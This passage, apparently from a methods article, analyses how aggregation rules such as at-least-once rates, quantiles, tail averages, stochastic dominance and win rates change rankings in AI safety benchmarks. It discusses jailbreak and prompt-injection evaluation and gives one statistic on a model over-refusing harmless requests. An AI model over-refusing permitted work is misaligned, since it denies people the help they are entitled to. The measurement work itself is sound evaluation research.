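K should match the number of tries that somebody will really have, and whether those tries go to one prompt or to many. Models X and Y rank differently depending on the case:

| Case | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tries at one prompt | 63% | 3% |
| One try at each of 100 different prompts | 63% | 78% |
| Expected failures in a million requests | 10,000 | 15,000 |

An attacker with a particular goal repeats the same request, so the at-least-once rate applies, with K set by the attacker's budget. Evaluators can measure that budget in tries or in computing power. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG, with its usual settings, needs 256,000 runs of a model to prepare a single attack, which it then tries once. PAIR makes up to 60 tries per prompt but needs only about 60,000 runs, not counting the judge's. PAIR's budget is therefore up to 60 times GCG's in tries, but less than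 a quarter of it in computing power. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate before comparing attacks.

An ordinary user sends many different prompts and seldom repeats one. If each is a random draw from the same population, the chance of at least one failure in K prompts is 1 − (1 − m)ᴷ, where m is the one-shot rate. This chance doesn't depend on how failures are distributed across prompts, so Y is worse than X for this user at every K. Real users return to the same subjects, so they fall somewhere between the two cases. OpenAI's forecast of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns would give someone with 1,000 turns about an 8% chance of encountering at least one, if violations were spread evenly over users. They probably aren't, because only a minority of people ask for that kind of material.

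The at-least-once rate stops being useful when it is applied to a company's total traffic. Angell and colleagues point out that if a service gets a million queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million produces an average of one harmful output a day. The chance of at least one on any given day is 63%. With a billion queries a day, the chance is practically 100%, even for a model a hundred times safer. The expected number of failures still distinguishes the two models, at 1,000 a day for the first and 10 for the safer one. That number is the one-shot rate multiplied by the traffic, so at this scale the evaluator is using the arithmetic mean again.

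The exception is harm so serious that even a single occurrence would be unacceptable. Commenting on a case where 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed, Willison (2026) notes that those failures don't guarantee safety against a more sophisticated attack, and still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. 6,000 independent failures put the success rate of similar attempts below about one in 2,000, so a million attempts could still include a success.

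For the chance of any failure in a billion requests to stay under 1%, the failure rate per request must be below one in 100 billion. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 met that standard on one question, about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, with a rate of 5 in a trillion. Paraphrasing the question to ask for ways to "belittle" someone raised the estimated rate to 1.5 in 1,000.

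## Quantiles and averages of the worst tail

The arithmetic mean uses all of a model's results, while the worst case depends on a single one. Evaluators who want a measure between the two can look at the prompts with the worst scores, up to a fixed share such as 5%. A *quantile* is the score at which that share begins, and a *tail average* is the mean score within it.

Suppose a judge rates the harm in ten responses from 0 to 10, and the sorted ratings are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9. The 80th percentile, or 0.8 quantile, is the lowest value with at least 80% of the ratings at or below it. Eight of the ten ratings are 3 or lower, so the 80th percentile is 3. The tail average for the worst 20% is the mean of 6 and 9, which is 7.5. The mean of all ten ratings is 2.2 and the maximum is 9.

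In finance, these rules go by the names Value at Risk (VaR) and Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR). For a harm score L and a level α between 0 and 1,

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha=\inf\{x:\Pr(L\le x)\ge\alpha\},\qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \text{VaR}_u\,du.$$

The second formula averages the quantiles from α to 1. At α = 0 it gives the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the maximum. Raising α therefore reduces compensation, much as lowering the exponent of a power mean does for safety scores.

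### Two models with the same percentile

Models D and E have each answered 100 prompts, again with harm ratings from 0 to 10:

| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 95 lowest ratings | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Five highest ratings | 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 8, 9, 9, 10, 10 |
| Mean of all 100 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 95th percentile | 4 | 4 |
| Tail average, worst 5% | 5.4 | 9.2 |

Both models have the same mean and 95th percentile, although E's worst responses are far more harmful. The percentile doesn't depend on how high the ratings above it are, so it would still be 4 if all five of E's worst ratings were 10.

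A percentile can also miss harms that come from different sources. Suppose a model's responses contain serious bias, rated 10, on four of 100 prompts and dangerous misinformation, also rated 10, on four others. The 95th percentile is zero for each kind of harm but 10 for their sum. The average of the worst 5% is 8 for each kind and 10 for the sum. The tail average of a sum never exceeds the sum of the separate tail averages, which is one reason risk theorists call CVaR a *coherent* measure.

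The two rules can rank models in opposite orders by failure rate. Model X, from the comparison of repeated attempts, fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while model Y fails half the time on 3% of prompts and never on the rest. The 95th percentile of the failure rate is 1% for X and zero for Y, but the average over the worst 5% of prompts is 1% for X and 30% for Y.

Some papers define the tail average as the mean of all scores at or above the quantile. That works when the scores are all different, but Y's quantile is zero and all of its scores are at or above zero, so this definition would just give Y's overall average, 1.5%.

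Neither rule adds much to the mean when verdicts are yes-or-no. A model that fails on 4% of prompts has a 95th percentile of 0, and one that fails on 6% has a 95th percentile of 1. The tail average is the failure rate divided by 5%, capped at 1, so it ranks models exactly as the mean does if they fail on less than 5% of prompts and gives all other models the same score.

### From the tested prompts to new ones

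Model E's 95th percentile shows that 95% of the tested prompts scored 4 or lower, and its tail average shows that the worst 5% scored 9.2 on average. Either figure can be applied to new prompts only if they resemble the tested ones, and only with a margin for chance variation.

If the 100 prompts are independent draws from a larger population, the second-highest rating is an upper bound on the population's 95th percentile with about 96% confidence. That bound is 6 for D and 10 for E. E's bound is uninformative because the scale stops at 10. With fewer than 59 prompts, even the highest rating doesn't bound the 95th percentile with 95% confidence.

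Both numbers also depend on how many easy prompts the test contains. If the evaluator added 100 prompts on which E scored zero, the worst 5% would grow from five prompts to ten. The next five prompts would have ratings of 4 or lower, so E's tail average would fall from 9.2 to at most 6.6.

### The strongest tenth of jailbreaks

*Goodness@0.1* applies a tail average to attacks instead of prompts. It is part of StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced the benchmark because many papers were reporting near-perfect attack success rates based on poor evaluations. One paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. StrongREJECT uses specific, answerable requests in six categories of content that models widely refuse.

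The evaluator combines each prompt with many jailbreak techniques, and a grader rates the responses. OpenAI defines goodness@0.1 as the model's safety against the top 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt. With 30 techniques, only the three most successful on each prompt would count, and those three can differ between prompts. The natural way to calculate the score is to average safety over those three and then over the prompts. A model that resisted 27 techniques on every prompt and failed against the other three would score 0.90 on a plain average and zero on goodness@0.1.

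In February 2025, OpenAI published these results, along with plain accuracy on jailbreaks that human testers had written:

| Model | Human-sourced jailbreaks | StrongREJECT goodness@0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| o1 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Although GPT-4.5 refused 69% of harmless image requests, it ranks first of the three models on the human-sourced jailbreaks and last on goodness@0.1. The three are almost level on the jailbreaks, but o1 leads by 50 points on goodness@0.1. The two columns use different prompts as well as different aggregation rules, so either could explain the difference.

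In its later system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI still reported StrongREJECT scores but changed the aggregation rule to the share of outputs that were not unsafe. On that measure, o1 scored 0.97, up from 0.87, while o3 scored 0.97 and o4-mini 0.96.

When both rules are applied to the same results, each score limits the possible range of the other. If a model's average failure rate against the strongest tenth of attacks is T, its failure rate over all attacks must be between T/10 and T, because the remaining attacks have success rates between zero and T. For o1, T is 0.13, so its plain safety score should be between 0.87 and 0.987. The new score of 0.97 is in that range, so the change of rule could explain the whole rise.

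The change of rule alone can't explain GPT-4o's scores. With T at 0.63, its plain score should be no higher than 0.937, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives it StrongREJECT scores of 0.937, 0.955, 0.961 and 0.981 in four harm categories, an average of about 0.96. By then OpenAI was inserting known jailbreaks into prompts from its own refusal tests and using its own policy graders. It also notes in both later cards that scores for older models come from their latest versions, which may differ from the ones it tested at launch. The o1 figures therefore suggest that the rule has an effect but don't isolate it, which would require applying both rules to the same set of responses.

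The same named rule can give different results for the same model. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports a goodness@0.1 of 0.88 for o1, close to OpenAI's 0.87, but 0.22 for GPT-4o, compared with OpenAI's 0.37. The paper's fine-tuned version of GPT-4o scored 0.84, which is a gain of 0.62 over the paper's own baseline but 0.47 over the baseline in OpenAI's card.

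The score also depends on which techniques are tested. Suppose three out of 30 techniques break a prompt, for a score of zero. Adding 30 useless techniques would double the top tenth from three to six, and the score would rise to 0.5. An evaluator could therefore make a model look much more robust by adding techniques that don't work.

OpenAI's more recent results take other forms. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) evaluates static jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks separately, and OpenAI reports the multi-turn results at several attack budgets. According to Bao Yilong (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna resisted these attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget tested, so the choice among those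 budgets doesn't change which models lead.

### How SHARP scores a response

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) make the fullest use of a tail average in this field in *SHARP* (Social Harm Analysis via Risk Profiles). They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models and collected one response per prompt from each model. Three judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, rated the responses without being told which model had written them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among the models tested.

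The judges rated four dimensions of harm: bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and unreliable information. Abhishek and colleagues converted the ratings to scores from 0 to 1 and combined the judges with a formula between the mean and the maximum. Scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, for example, become 0.69, compared with a mean of 0.37. They then joined the four dimensions with a *union-of-failures* formula:

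$$H=1-\prod_{i=1}^{4}(1-h_i).$$

If each hᵢ were the probability of an independent failure, H would be the probability of at least one failure. Abhishek and colleagues don't interpret it that way, because the hᵢ are ratings of intensity and the dimensions are correlated. A single offensive sentence that scores 0.5 on all four dimensions gets an H of 0.94.

H clusters near 1 for bad responses, so they convert it to a *log-risk*, L = −log(1 − H + ε), where ε is one millionth. An H of 0.9 becomes 2.3, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. Each model's main score is the tail average of L over its worst 5% of prompts. Under their definition, that is 46 prompts, and the set differs from model to model.

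| Model | Mean log-risk | Tail average | 95% interval for the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.87 | 3.48 to 4.27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.90 | 3.34 to 4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 4.07 to 4.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 | 4.95 to 5.61 |
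| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 5.11 to 6.49 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 | 5.28 to 6.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.93 | 6.65 to 9.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 |

### One reversal in 55 pairs

Ranking the eleven models by tail average instead of mean risk changes the order of only one of the 55 pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro has a higher mean risk than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but a lower tail average.

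This reversal is within the noise. Abhishek and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing 901 prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the scores. The two models' intervals overlap on both measures. That doesn't rule out a real difference, because both models answered the same prompts and some of the error might cancel out in a direct comparison. The paper doesn't report a direct comparison for this pair. Treating the errors as independent gives a tail difference of 0.28, with an interval from about −0.30 to 0.87. The paper does report a paired interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it is about as wide as the independent calculation would suggest, so pairing seems to do little to reduce the error.

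Abhishek and colleagues use a different pair, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat, as their example of a "decision flip". They say the two have nearly the same mean risk but a different order once the tail counts. Their table contradicts this, since it ranks gpt-oss-120b seventh and DeepSeek eighth under both rules. The interval for the tail difference of 0.45 also includes zero, ranging from −0.23 to 1.25.

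The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure, but no pair in the table fits it. Wherever one model's tail average is twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as high. From best to worst model, the mean varies 14-fold and the tail average fivefold.

Other ways of summarising the results rank the 11 models similarly to the tail average of log-risk. That measure has a rank correlation of 0.973 with the tail average of overall harm intensity and 0.955 with the tail average of each response's worst dimension, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Its correlation with the plain mean of H is higher still, at 0.982, so Abhishek and colleagues could have used the plain mean to rank these models with very little change in the order.

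The choice of judges matters slightly more. The published correlations imply that removing either the Claude judge or the Gemini judge reverses the order of three pairs of models, while removing the GPT judge reverses none.

The rule makes a bigger difference to which harm looks worst. Unreliable information has the highest mean score of the four harms for all 11 models, but bias has the highest tail average for nine of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, has means of 0.117 for unreliable information and 0.100 for bias, but tail averages of 0.66 and 0.74. A developer using the mean would work on factual reliability first, while one using the tail average might start with bias. Part of this difference may arise because the researchers multiply the bias score by up to 1.5 when the bias is explicit or affects people in overlapping groups, which raises the highest bias scores. They warn against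 using the scores to compare the real severity of different harms.

### Few prompts in the tail

Forty-six prompts is a small sample, so confirming the measured gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if it is real, would take about 3,800 prompts instead of 901.

Still, 46 prompts are enough to detect large differences. Abhishek and colleagues could distinguish 44 of the 55 pairs of models by their tails, and they recommend sorting models into tiers instead of reading the table as a strict ranking. An evaluator could also set a limit on tail risk and exclude every model above it. A limit of 5 would work reasonably well here, because the intervals for the first six models lie entirely below it. A limit of 3.6 would admit Gemini 1.5 Pro and exclude Claude 3.5 Sonnet because of a difference that may be due to chance alone.

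The bootstrap also leaves out the randomness in a model's responses. With a single response per prompt, a high score can mean that the model usually handles the prompt badly or that this response was unusually bad. Differences between prompts account for 26% of the variance in log-risk, and differences between models account for 14%. The remaining 60% includes both differences in how models react to the same prompt and randomness in their responses. Collecting several responses per prompt would help to separate the two.

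Even then, selecting the worst results exaggerates them, as it does for the minimum. If an evaluator collected ten responses to each prompt from model X and averaged the measured failure rates over the worst 5% of prompts, the result would be about 11% instead of 1%. Nearly all of those prompts would have produced a single failure by chance. Retesting them would bring X's measured rate back to about 1%, as with a weakest category.

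### Choosing the cutoff

There is no mathematical reason to use the worst 5% of prompts rather than the worst 1% or 10%. The choice makes little difference for models D and E, but it greatly affects the gap between X and Y. Y fails 50% of the time on its worst 3% of prompts, 30% on its worst 5% and 15% on its worst 10%, while X fails 1% of the time at every cutoff.

Evaluators can check whether the choice of cutoff matters by reporting results for several. Abhishek and colleagues repeated their ranking with the worst 10% and the worst 2.5%. Their correlations show that each change swapped two neighbouring models, one of 55 possible pairs, so the cutoff isn't responsible for their main results. A smaller tail focuses on more serious failures but contains less data. With their prompts, the worst 1% would contain only nine or ten responses per model.

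The constant ε is less visible but could matter as much. A response with a bias score of exactly 1 adds 13.8 to the log-risk because ε is one millionth, and it would add 6.9 if ε were one thousandth. If one of the 46 responses in a model's tail had that score, this change in ε would shift the tail average by 0.15, about half the gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper's sensitivity checks cover the cutoff and the formula for combining judges, but not ε.

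### When harm scores only give an order

Averaging assumes that equal steps on the scale represent equal increases in harm, which judges' ratings rarely justify. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) documents that the StrongREJECT grader rates how convincing and how specific a response is, each from 1 to 5, with instructions to choose the higher number when unsure. A response rated 4 for specificity is more specific than one rated 2, but there is no reason to think it is twice as dangerous.

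Suppose one model's two worst responses both have an H of 0.90, and another model's two worst responses have 0.70 and 0.99. The second model has the lower average H, 0.845 compared with 0.90. Converting H to log-risk keeps the responses in the same order but gives the first model the lower average, 2.3 compared with 2.9.

In SHARP, switching from log-risk to H reverses the order of two models' tail averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower tail average than Qwen3 on log-risk (3.87 compared with 3.90) but a higher one on H (0.971 compared with 0.967). Ordinary means can also change order, as DeepSeek has a lower mean than Mistral Large on log-risk but a higher one on H. All these gaps are small and may be noise, but they show that the choice of scale can change a close ranking even when the aggregation rule and the responses stay the same.

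Abhishek and colleagues accept that their scores are only ordinal, and they limit their claims to comparisons between models under one fixed procedure. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because changing the scale can change the comparisons. They argue for log-risk because H hardly separates the worst models, with tail averages of 0.994 to 0.998 for the bottom five. Log-risk spreads the same five from 5.3 to 8.4, but that wider range is not evidence of larger differences in harm.

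A quantile avoids the problem because any conversion that preserves the order of responses also preserves the order of models by their 95th percentile. But the percentile can't distinguish D from E, so an evaluator with purely ordinal ratings has to give up either sensitivity to the severity of the tail or independence from the scale.

If an evaluator can describe an unacceptable response in words, such as one that gives working instructions for a weapon, a simpler option is to calculate the share of responses that fit the description. The evaluator then does not have to decide how far apart the ratings are, and serious failures stay separate from mild ones. This share is again an arithmetic mean, taken over a stricter yes-or-no verdict.

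## When a change of rule changes the ranking

In the examples so far, two models changed places in the harm scores of Abhishek and colleagues, two in the air traffic test, and models X and Y as the number of attempts grew. Most pairs in most published tables keep their order. An evaluator can often tell in advance which pairs are safe from a *ranking flip*, a change of order that comes from the rule alone, by checking whether one model's scores *dominate* the other's. This means that they are better in a sense strong enough that every rule in a whole class ranks that model higher.

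### Three kinds of dominance

If model A is at least as safe as model B on every task, no monotone rule can rank B above A. A rule is *monotone* if raising a score never lowers the result, which is true of all the means, the minimum, quantiles and tail averages. B's scores can be raised one at a time until they match A's, and the result never falls, so B's original result can't be higher than A's. This holds whatever weights the tasks have, though the models may tie under a rule that doesn't use every score.

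Now suppose the model loses on some tasks, but when the evaluator sorts both models' scores from worst to best, it does at least as well at every position. Shuffling a model's scores among the tasks doesn't change the result of a rule that weights all tasks equally, so the evaluator can treat positions in the sorted lists as tasks and repeat the same argument. All equal-weight monotone rules therefore agree on such a pair, but a rule with unequal weights can still reverse the ranking.

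The weakest of the three comparisons uses running totals, adding up each model's scores from the worst upwards. If one model's total is at least as high as its rival's at every step, then it also scores at least as high on the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means, the minimum and the tail average. For the minimum, the arithmetic mean and the tail average, this follows directly, because the first total is the minimum, the last is the arithmetic mean times the number of tasks, and the total after k tasks is k times the average of the worst k. For the geometric and harmonic means, it follows from a classic theorem that the rival's scores can always be turned into the better model's by raising scores and by *transfers*, which take a little from a strong score and give the same amount to a weaker one. A transfer raises both of these means because a gain on a weak score raises them more than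 an equal loss on a strong one lowers them.

A quantile can rank one model above another even when its running totals are lower. A model that scores 0.80 on three tasks has running totals of 0.80, 1.60 and 2.40, while one that scores 0.50, 0.90 and 0.90 has 0.50, 1.40 and 2.30. The first model is ahead at every step, but its median is 0.80 and the second model's is 0.90. The geometric mean of failure rates also ranks the second model higher, because it rewards uneven scores.

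The running example has these totals:

| Model | Worst task | Worst two | Worst three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.58 | 2.57 | 3.56 |
| C | 0.70 | 1.64 | 2.59 | 3.55 |
| B | 0.87 | 1.74 | 2.62 | 3.50 |

Every pair of models crosses, so their ranking can change with the rule, and it did under the five rules. The order is B, C, A in each of the first three columns and reverses only in the last. A ranks first under the arithmetic mean because its final total is 0.01 higher than C's and 0.06 higher than B's. If A scored two points lower on each of tasks 1 to 3, it would tie with B on the arithmetic mean and trail B on the minimum, the other two means and the average of the worst two or three tasks.

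Evaluators can often skip the middle columns. Suppose one model is ahead on the lowest sorted scores and behind from some point onwards. Its lead in the running totals grows and then shrinks, so it is smallest at either the first or the last total. If that model has both the higher minimum and the higher average, it is therefore ahead in every running total. With only two scores per model, checking the minimum and the average is always enough.

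### Stochastic dominance

Economists use the same comparisons to choose between risky investments. They call the comparison of sorted scores *first-order stochastic dominance* and the comparison of running totals *second-order stochastic dominance*. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, first posted in 2023, applied both to language models. If Q(p) is the p-quantile of a model's scores, with higher scores being better, model X dominates model Y to the first order when

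$$Q_X(p)\ge Q_Y(p)\quad\text{for all } p,$$

and to the second order when

$$\int_0^p Q_X(t)\,dt\;\ge\;\int_0^p Q_Y(t)\,dt\quad\text{for all } p.$$

Anyone who likes higher scores should prefer X if it has first-order dominance. If it has second-order dominance, the same holds for anyone who also dislikes risk.

Nitsure and colleagues compare scores for individual responses. Each model has thousands of these, so two models' curves are likely to cross somewhere. They therefore measure how badly dominance fails. For the second-order version, they divide the squared gap between the two running-total curves wherever X is behind by the squared gap over the whole range. The ratio is 0 if X dominates and 1 if Y does. In the running example, B's ratio against A is about 0.008, so this test ranks B well above A even though A has the higher average. Treating such a small violation as negligible is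 also a choice about compensation, because it gives little weight to A's advantage at the top.

The toxicity test used about 200,000 completions from each of five open models. The first-order and second-order versions produced the same overall ranking. Changing the toxicity classifier's input had more effect. Falcon 40B came fourth when the classifier read only the model's completion, and second when it read the prompt and completion together.

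### Four models with two scores each

Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026), in *ProMoral-Bench*, tested four models with ten *prompting strategies*, which are standard ways of wording a request, such as including worked examples. They gave each model a competence score for moral judgements and a safety score for resisting jailbreaks without refusing harmless requests. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of the two. The arithmetic mean and the minimum follow from the same figures:

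| Model | Competence | Safety | Arithmetic | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.800 | 0.710 | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.710 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.722 | 0.596 | 0.659 | 0.653 | 0.596 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.688 | 0.626 | 0.657 | 0.655 | 0.626 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.621 | 0.639 | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.621 |

GPT-4.1 has the best score in both parts, so it ranks first under every monotone rule, whatever the weights. DeepSeek scores lower on safety than Gemini, but it ranks ahead under every rule that weights the two parts equally, because its lower score is above Gemini's lower score (0.626 vs. 0.621) and its higher score is above Gemini's higher score (0.688 vs. 0.639). Gemini would overtake it in a weighted average only if safety had more than 84% of the weight.

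Claude's rank depends on the aggregation function. It ranks second under the arithmetic mean, third under the harmonic mean and fourth under the minimum. Claude and DeepSeek differ by only about 0.002 under either mean, and Thomas and colleagues found no significant difference between them.

They also ranked the ten prompting strategies by the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and a reweighted harmonic mean, and no strategy moved by more than one place. Going by the published scores, ranking by the minimum wouldn't move any further either. Each strategy has only two scores, so switching between these rules can't reverse the order of two strategies if one has both the higher average and the higher minimum. That is true of 41 of the 45 pairs. Most of the strategies are also far apart, with overall scores from 0.22 to 0.80.

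### Equal averages, different worst categories

Kim, An and colleagues (2026), in *KSAFE-MM*, a Korean safety benchmark that combines text with images, tested 12 models on 11 categories of harm. One part of the benchmark concerns risks specific to Korean culture. Four of the models have almost the same average attack success rate on it:

| Model | Average over prompts | Average over categories | Worst category | Median category |
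|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 8B | 32.6% | 33.0% | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 32.8% | 33.3% | 67.1% | 30.1% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 32.9% | 33.3% | 71.9% | 29.5% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 33.0% | 32.4% | 58.6% | 32.5% |

Phi-4 looks the least safe of the four in the first and last columns and the safest in the middle two. If the categories count equally and we add up failures starting from the worst category, Phi-4 has the lowest running total at every step. All three means of the safety scores must therefore favour Phi-4, as must the minimum and the tail average. The median is an exception, which the theory allows, because Phi-4 does slightly worse in the middling categories.

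The differences between the averages are too small to take seriously. Weapons is the worst category for all four models, and the differences there are harder to dismiss because each model received about 1,000 weapons prompts, although most were jailbreak versions of the same 92 questions.

The benchmark's other part covers general risks, with 150 prompts in each category. GPT-5 nano is the safest model on it under every equal-weight monotone rule, because its sorted category rates are at least as good as each rival's at every position. Last place depends on the rule. A.X-4.0-VL-Light has the worst overall attack success rate, at 61.6%, nearly 17 points above the next-worst model. Ranking models by their worst category instead puts Ministral-3 14B last, with 149 harmful responses out of 150 on political and religious neutrality, against 148 for A.X. Eight of the 12 models fail more than 90%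 of the time in that category, so it does little to distinguish them.

Differences between categories account for about 70% of the variation in this table and differences between models for 18%. The remaining 12% reflects each model's particular strengths and weaknesses, along with chance, and flips in the ranking come from this part. Large differences between categories can't cause a flip by themselves. If a hard category raised every model's failure rate by the same amount, the safest model would be safest in every category, and all monotone rules would agree.

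### Changing the mean on a larger benchmark

ATLAS, the test of how well models handle long texts, gives a larger example, though it measures ability rather than safety. Huang and colleagues ranked 26 models by the harmonic mean of three category scores. Rankings by the arithmetic and geometric means had correlations of at least 0.995 with the original ranking. When models were ranked by the lowest of their three scores, the correlation was 0.945 for texts of up to 128,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and 0.988 for texts of up to a million.

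Correlations this close to 1 are easier to understand as counts of reversed pairs. *Kendall's τ*, another measure of agreement between rankings, equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs in reversed order if there are no ties. The 26 models form 325 pairs. On the shorter texts, the published values of τ imply that switching from the harmonic to the geometric mean reverses two pairs, switching to the arithmetic mean four, and switching to the minimum 31. The minimum moves one model by seven places.

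Other choices change the ranking more than the choice of mean does. Extending the test from 128,000 to a million tokens reverses the order of 19 pairs of models. Dropping one of the three categories reverses 20 pairs and lifts Kimi-Linear from 24th to 18th, because it had scored only 29.4 out of 100 in that category.

There are two reasons to expect so few models to swap places when the harmonic mean replaces the arithmetic mean. First, the models' overall scores range from 33 to 78, so most pairs are far apart. Second, Huang and colleagues apply the harmonic mean only at the last step, after arithmetic means within each category have already reduced the effect of a terrible result on one test. The finding therefore doesn't show that applying the harmonic mean directly to all the individual tests would change the ranking as little.

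### Mean win rate

Unlike the rules so far, the *mean win rate* of a model depends on the other models' results as well as its own. It is the share of the other models that a model beats on a task, averaged over the tasks. In the running example, A beats both other models on three tasks and neither on the fourth, so its mean win rate is 0.75. C has 0.50 and B has 0.25.

Now add some weak models that each score 0.50 on tasks 1 to 3 and 0.65 on task 4. All three original models beat them on the first three tasks, but only B and C beat them on the fourth:

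| Weak models added | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | A, C, B |
| Three | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 | C, A, B |
| Five | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.86 | C, B, A |

A drops from first to last among the original three models, even though none of their scores has changed and nobody would choose any of the new models.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows with real data that adding a model can reverse the order of two others. The paper ranks models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, by their average rank on accuracy, response time and length of output. Average rank, also known as the *Borda count*, gives the same order as the mean win rate. For world history, the paper ranks the 15 most accurate models with complete data, then adds a version of Llama 2. Llama 2 was less accurate than all of them, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus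 and slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude lost a place on speed and GPT-3.5 did not. Claude dropped from third to fifth overall, behind GPT-3.5. The paper found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Speed and accuracy often trade off against each other, so these results probably overstate how often adding a model would change a ranking based on safety tasks. But Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) found the same instability in *VOTE'N'RANK* using GLUE, an older collection of language tests with 30 systems on its leaderboard. They started with two systems, added the others one by one in random order, and counted how often an added system changed the order of those already ranked. This happened about eight times per run on average with the Borda count, and never with the arithmetic or geometric mean.

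Other results from Rofin and colleagues fit the pattern of uneven profiles. The arithmetic and geometric means put the same seven systems at the top. The human baseline, which was best on several tasks but not others, rose by up to 13 places under some alternatives and came second under a rule that counts only first places.

They also report low correlations between the full rankings, including a τ of 0.56 between the arithmetic and geometric means, but these figures are hard to believe. The reported τ of 0.41 between the Borda count and the arithmetic mean implies that about 128 of the 435 pairs of systems changed order. But the two rules agree on which seven systems are at the top and which seven are at the bottom, so only the 162 pairs within the top, middle and bottom groups could have changed order. About four-fifths of those pairs would have to be reversed.

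The mean win rate also doesn't reflect the size of a win or loss, so a model that loses narrowly on most prompts can have the same win rate as one that fails disastrously on them. When Nitsure and colleagues tested 12 models on following instructions, Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate but close to last under every method that accounted for the whole distribution of scores.

Comparing each pair of models directly doesn't solve the problem. In the formal logic results that Gordienko and colleagues analysed, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Under a majority vote among the three measures, each model therefore beats one of the other two and loses to the other, so the vote doesn't rank them. Such cycles occurred on 51 of the 57 subjects.

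These are examples of a general limit that Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. With at least three models and two measures, no rule that uses only rankings can always produce a consistent order, place one model above another when every measure does, prevent a single measure from deciding everything, and compare two models without regard to the others. The arithmetic mean avoids this limit because it uses the scores themselves, but those scores must be on a comparable scale. Rescaling them can make the comparison of two models depend on the others again. Thomas and colleagues, for example, set the lowest result in their study to 0 and the highest to 1 on each measure, so removing an extreme result can change the other models' scores.

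### Flips caused by the judge

A rule for combining judges can reorder models as well. Kim and colleagues used two judge models and counted a response as harmful if either judge flagged it. Requiring both to flag it lowered the average attack success rate from 30.9% to 13.8% on the cultural part of their benchmark, and from 37.9% to 19.2% on the general part. On the general part, τ between the two rankings was 0.52, which means that about 16 of the 66 pairs of models changed order. Kim and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the rule changes the size of the rates but not the safety ordering. The most and least vulnerable models did stay the same in each part.

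Even the wording of a judge's instructions can change the ranking. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them using 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The measured rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and rewording the instructions without changing their structure or the judge's assigned role could shift it by 20.1 percentage points.

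The average τ between two of these rankings was 0.89, which means that changing the wording changed the order of slightly less than one of the 15 model pairs on average. When Zhang also varied the judge model, the average τ fell to 0.74. With one judge, MiniMax M2 ranked safest and DeepSeek V3 least safe under nearly every wording, while GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had similar rates, often swapped places.

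Counting reversed pairs allows a rough comparison with the effect of aggregation rules, although the studies cover different models and tests:

| Change | Pairs reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|
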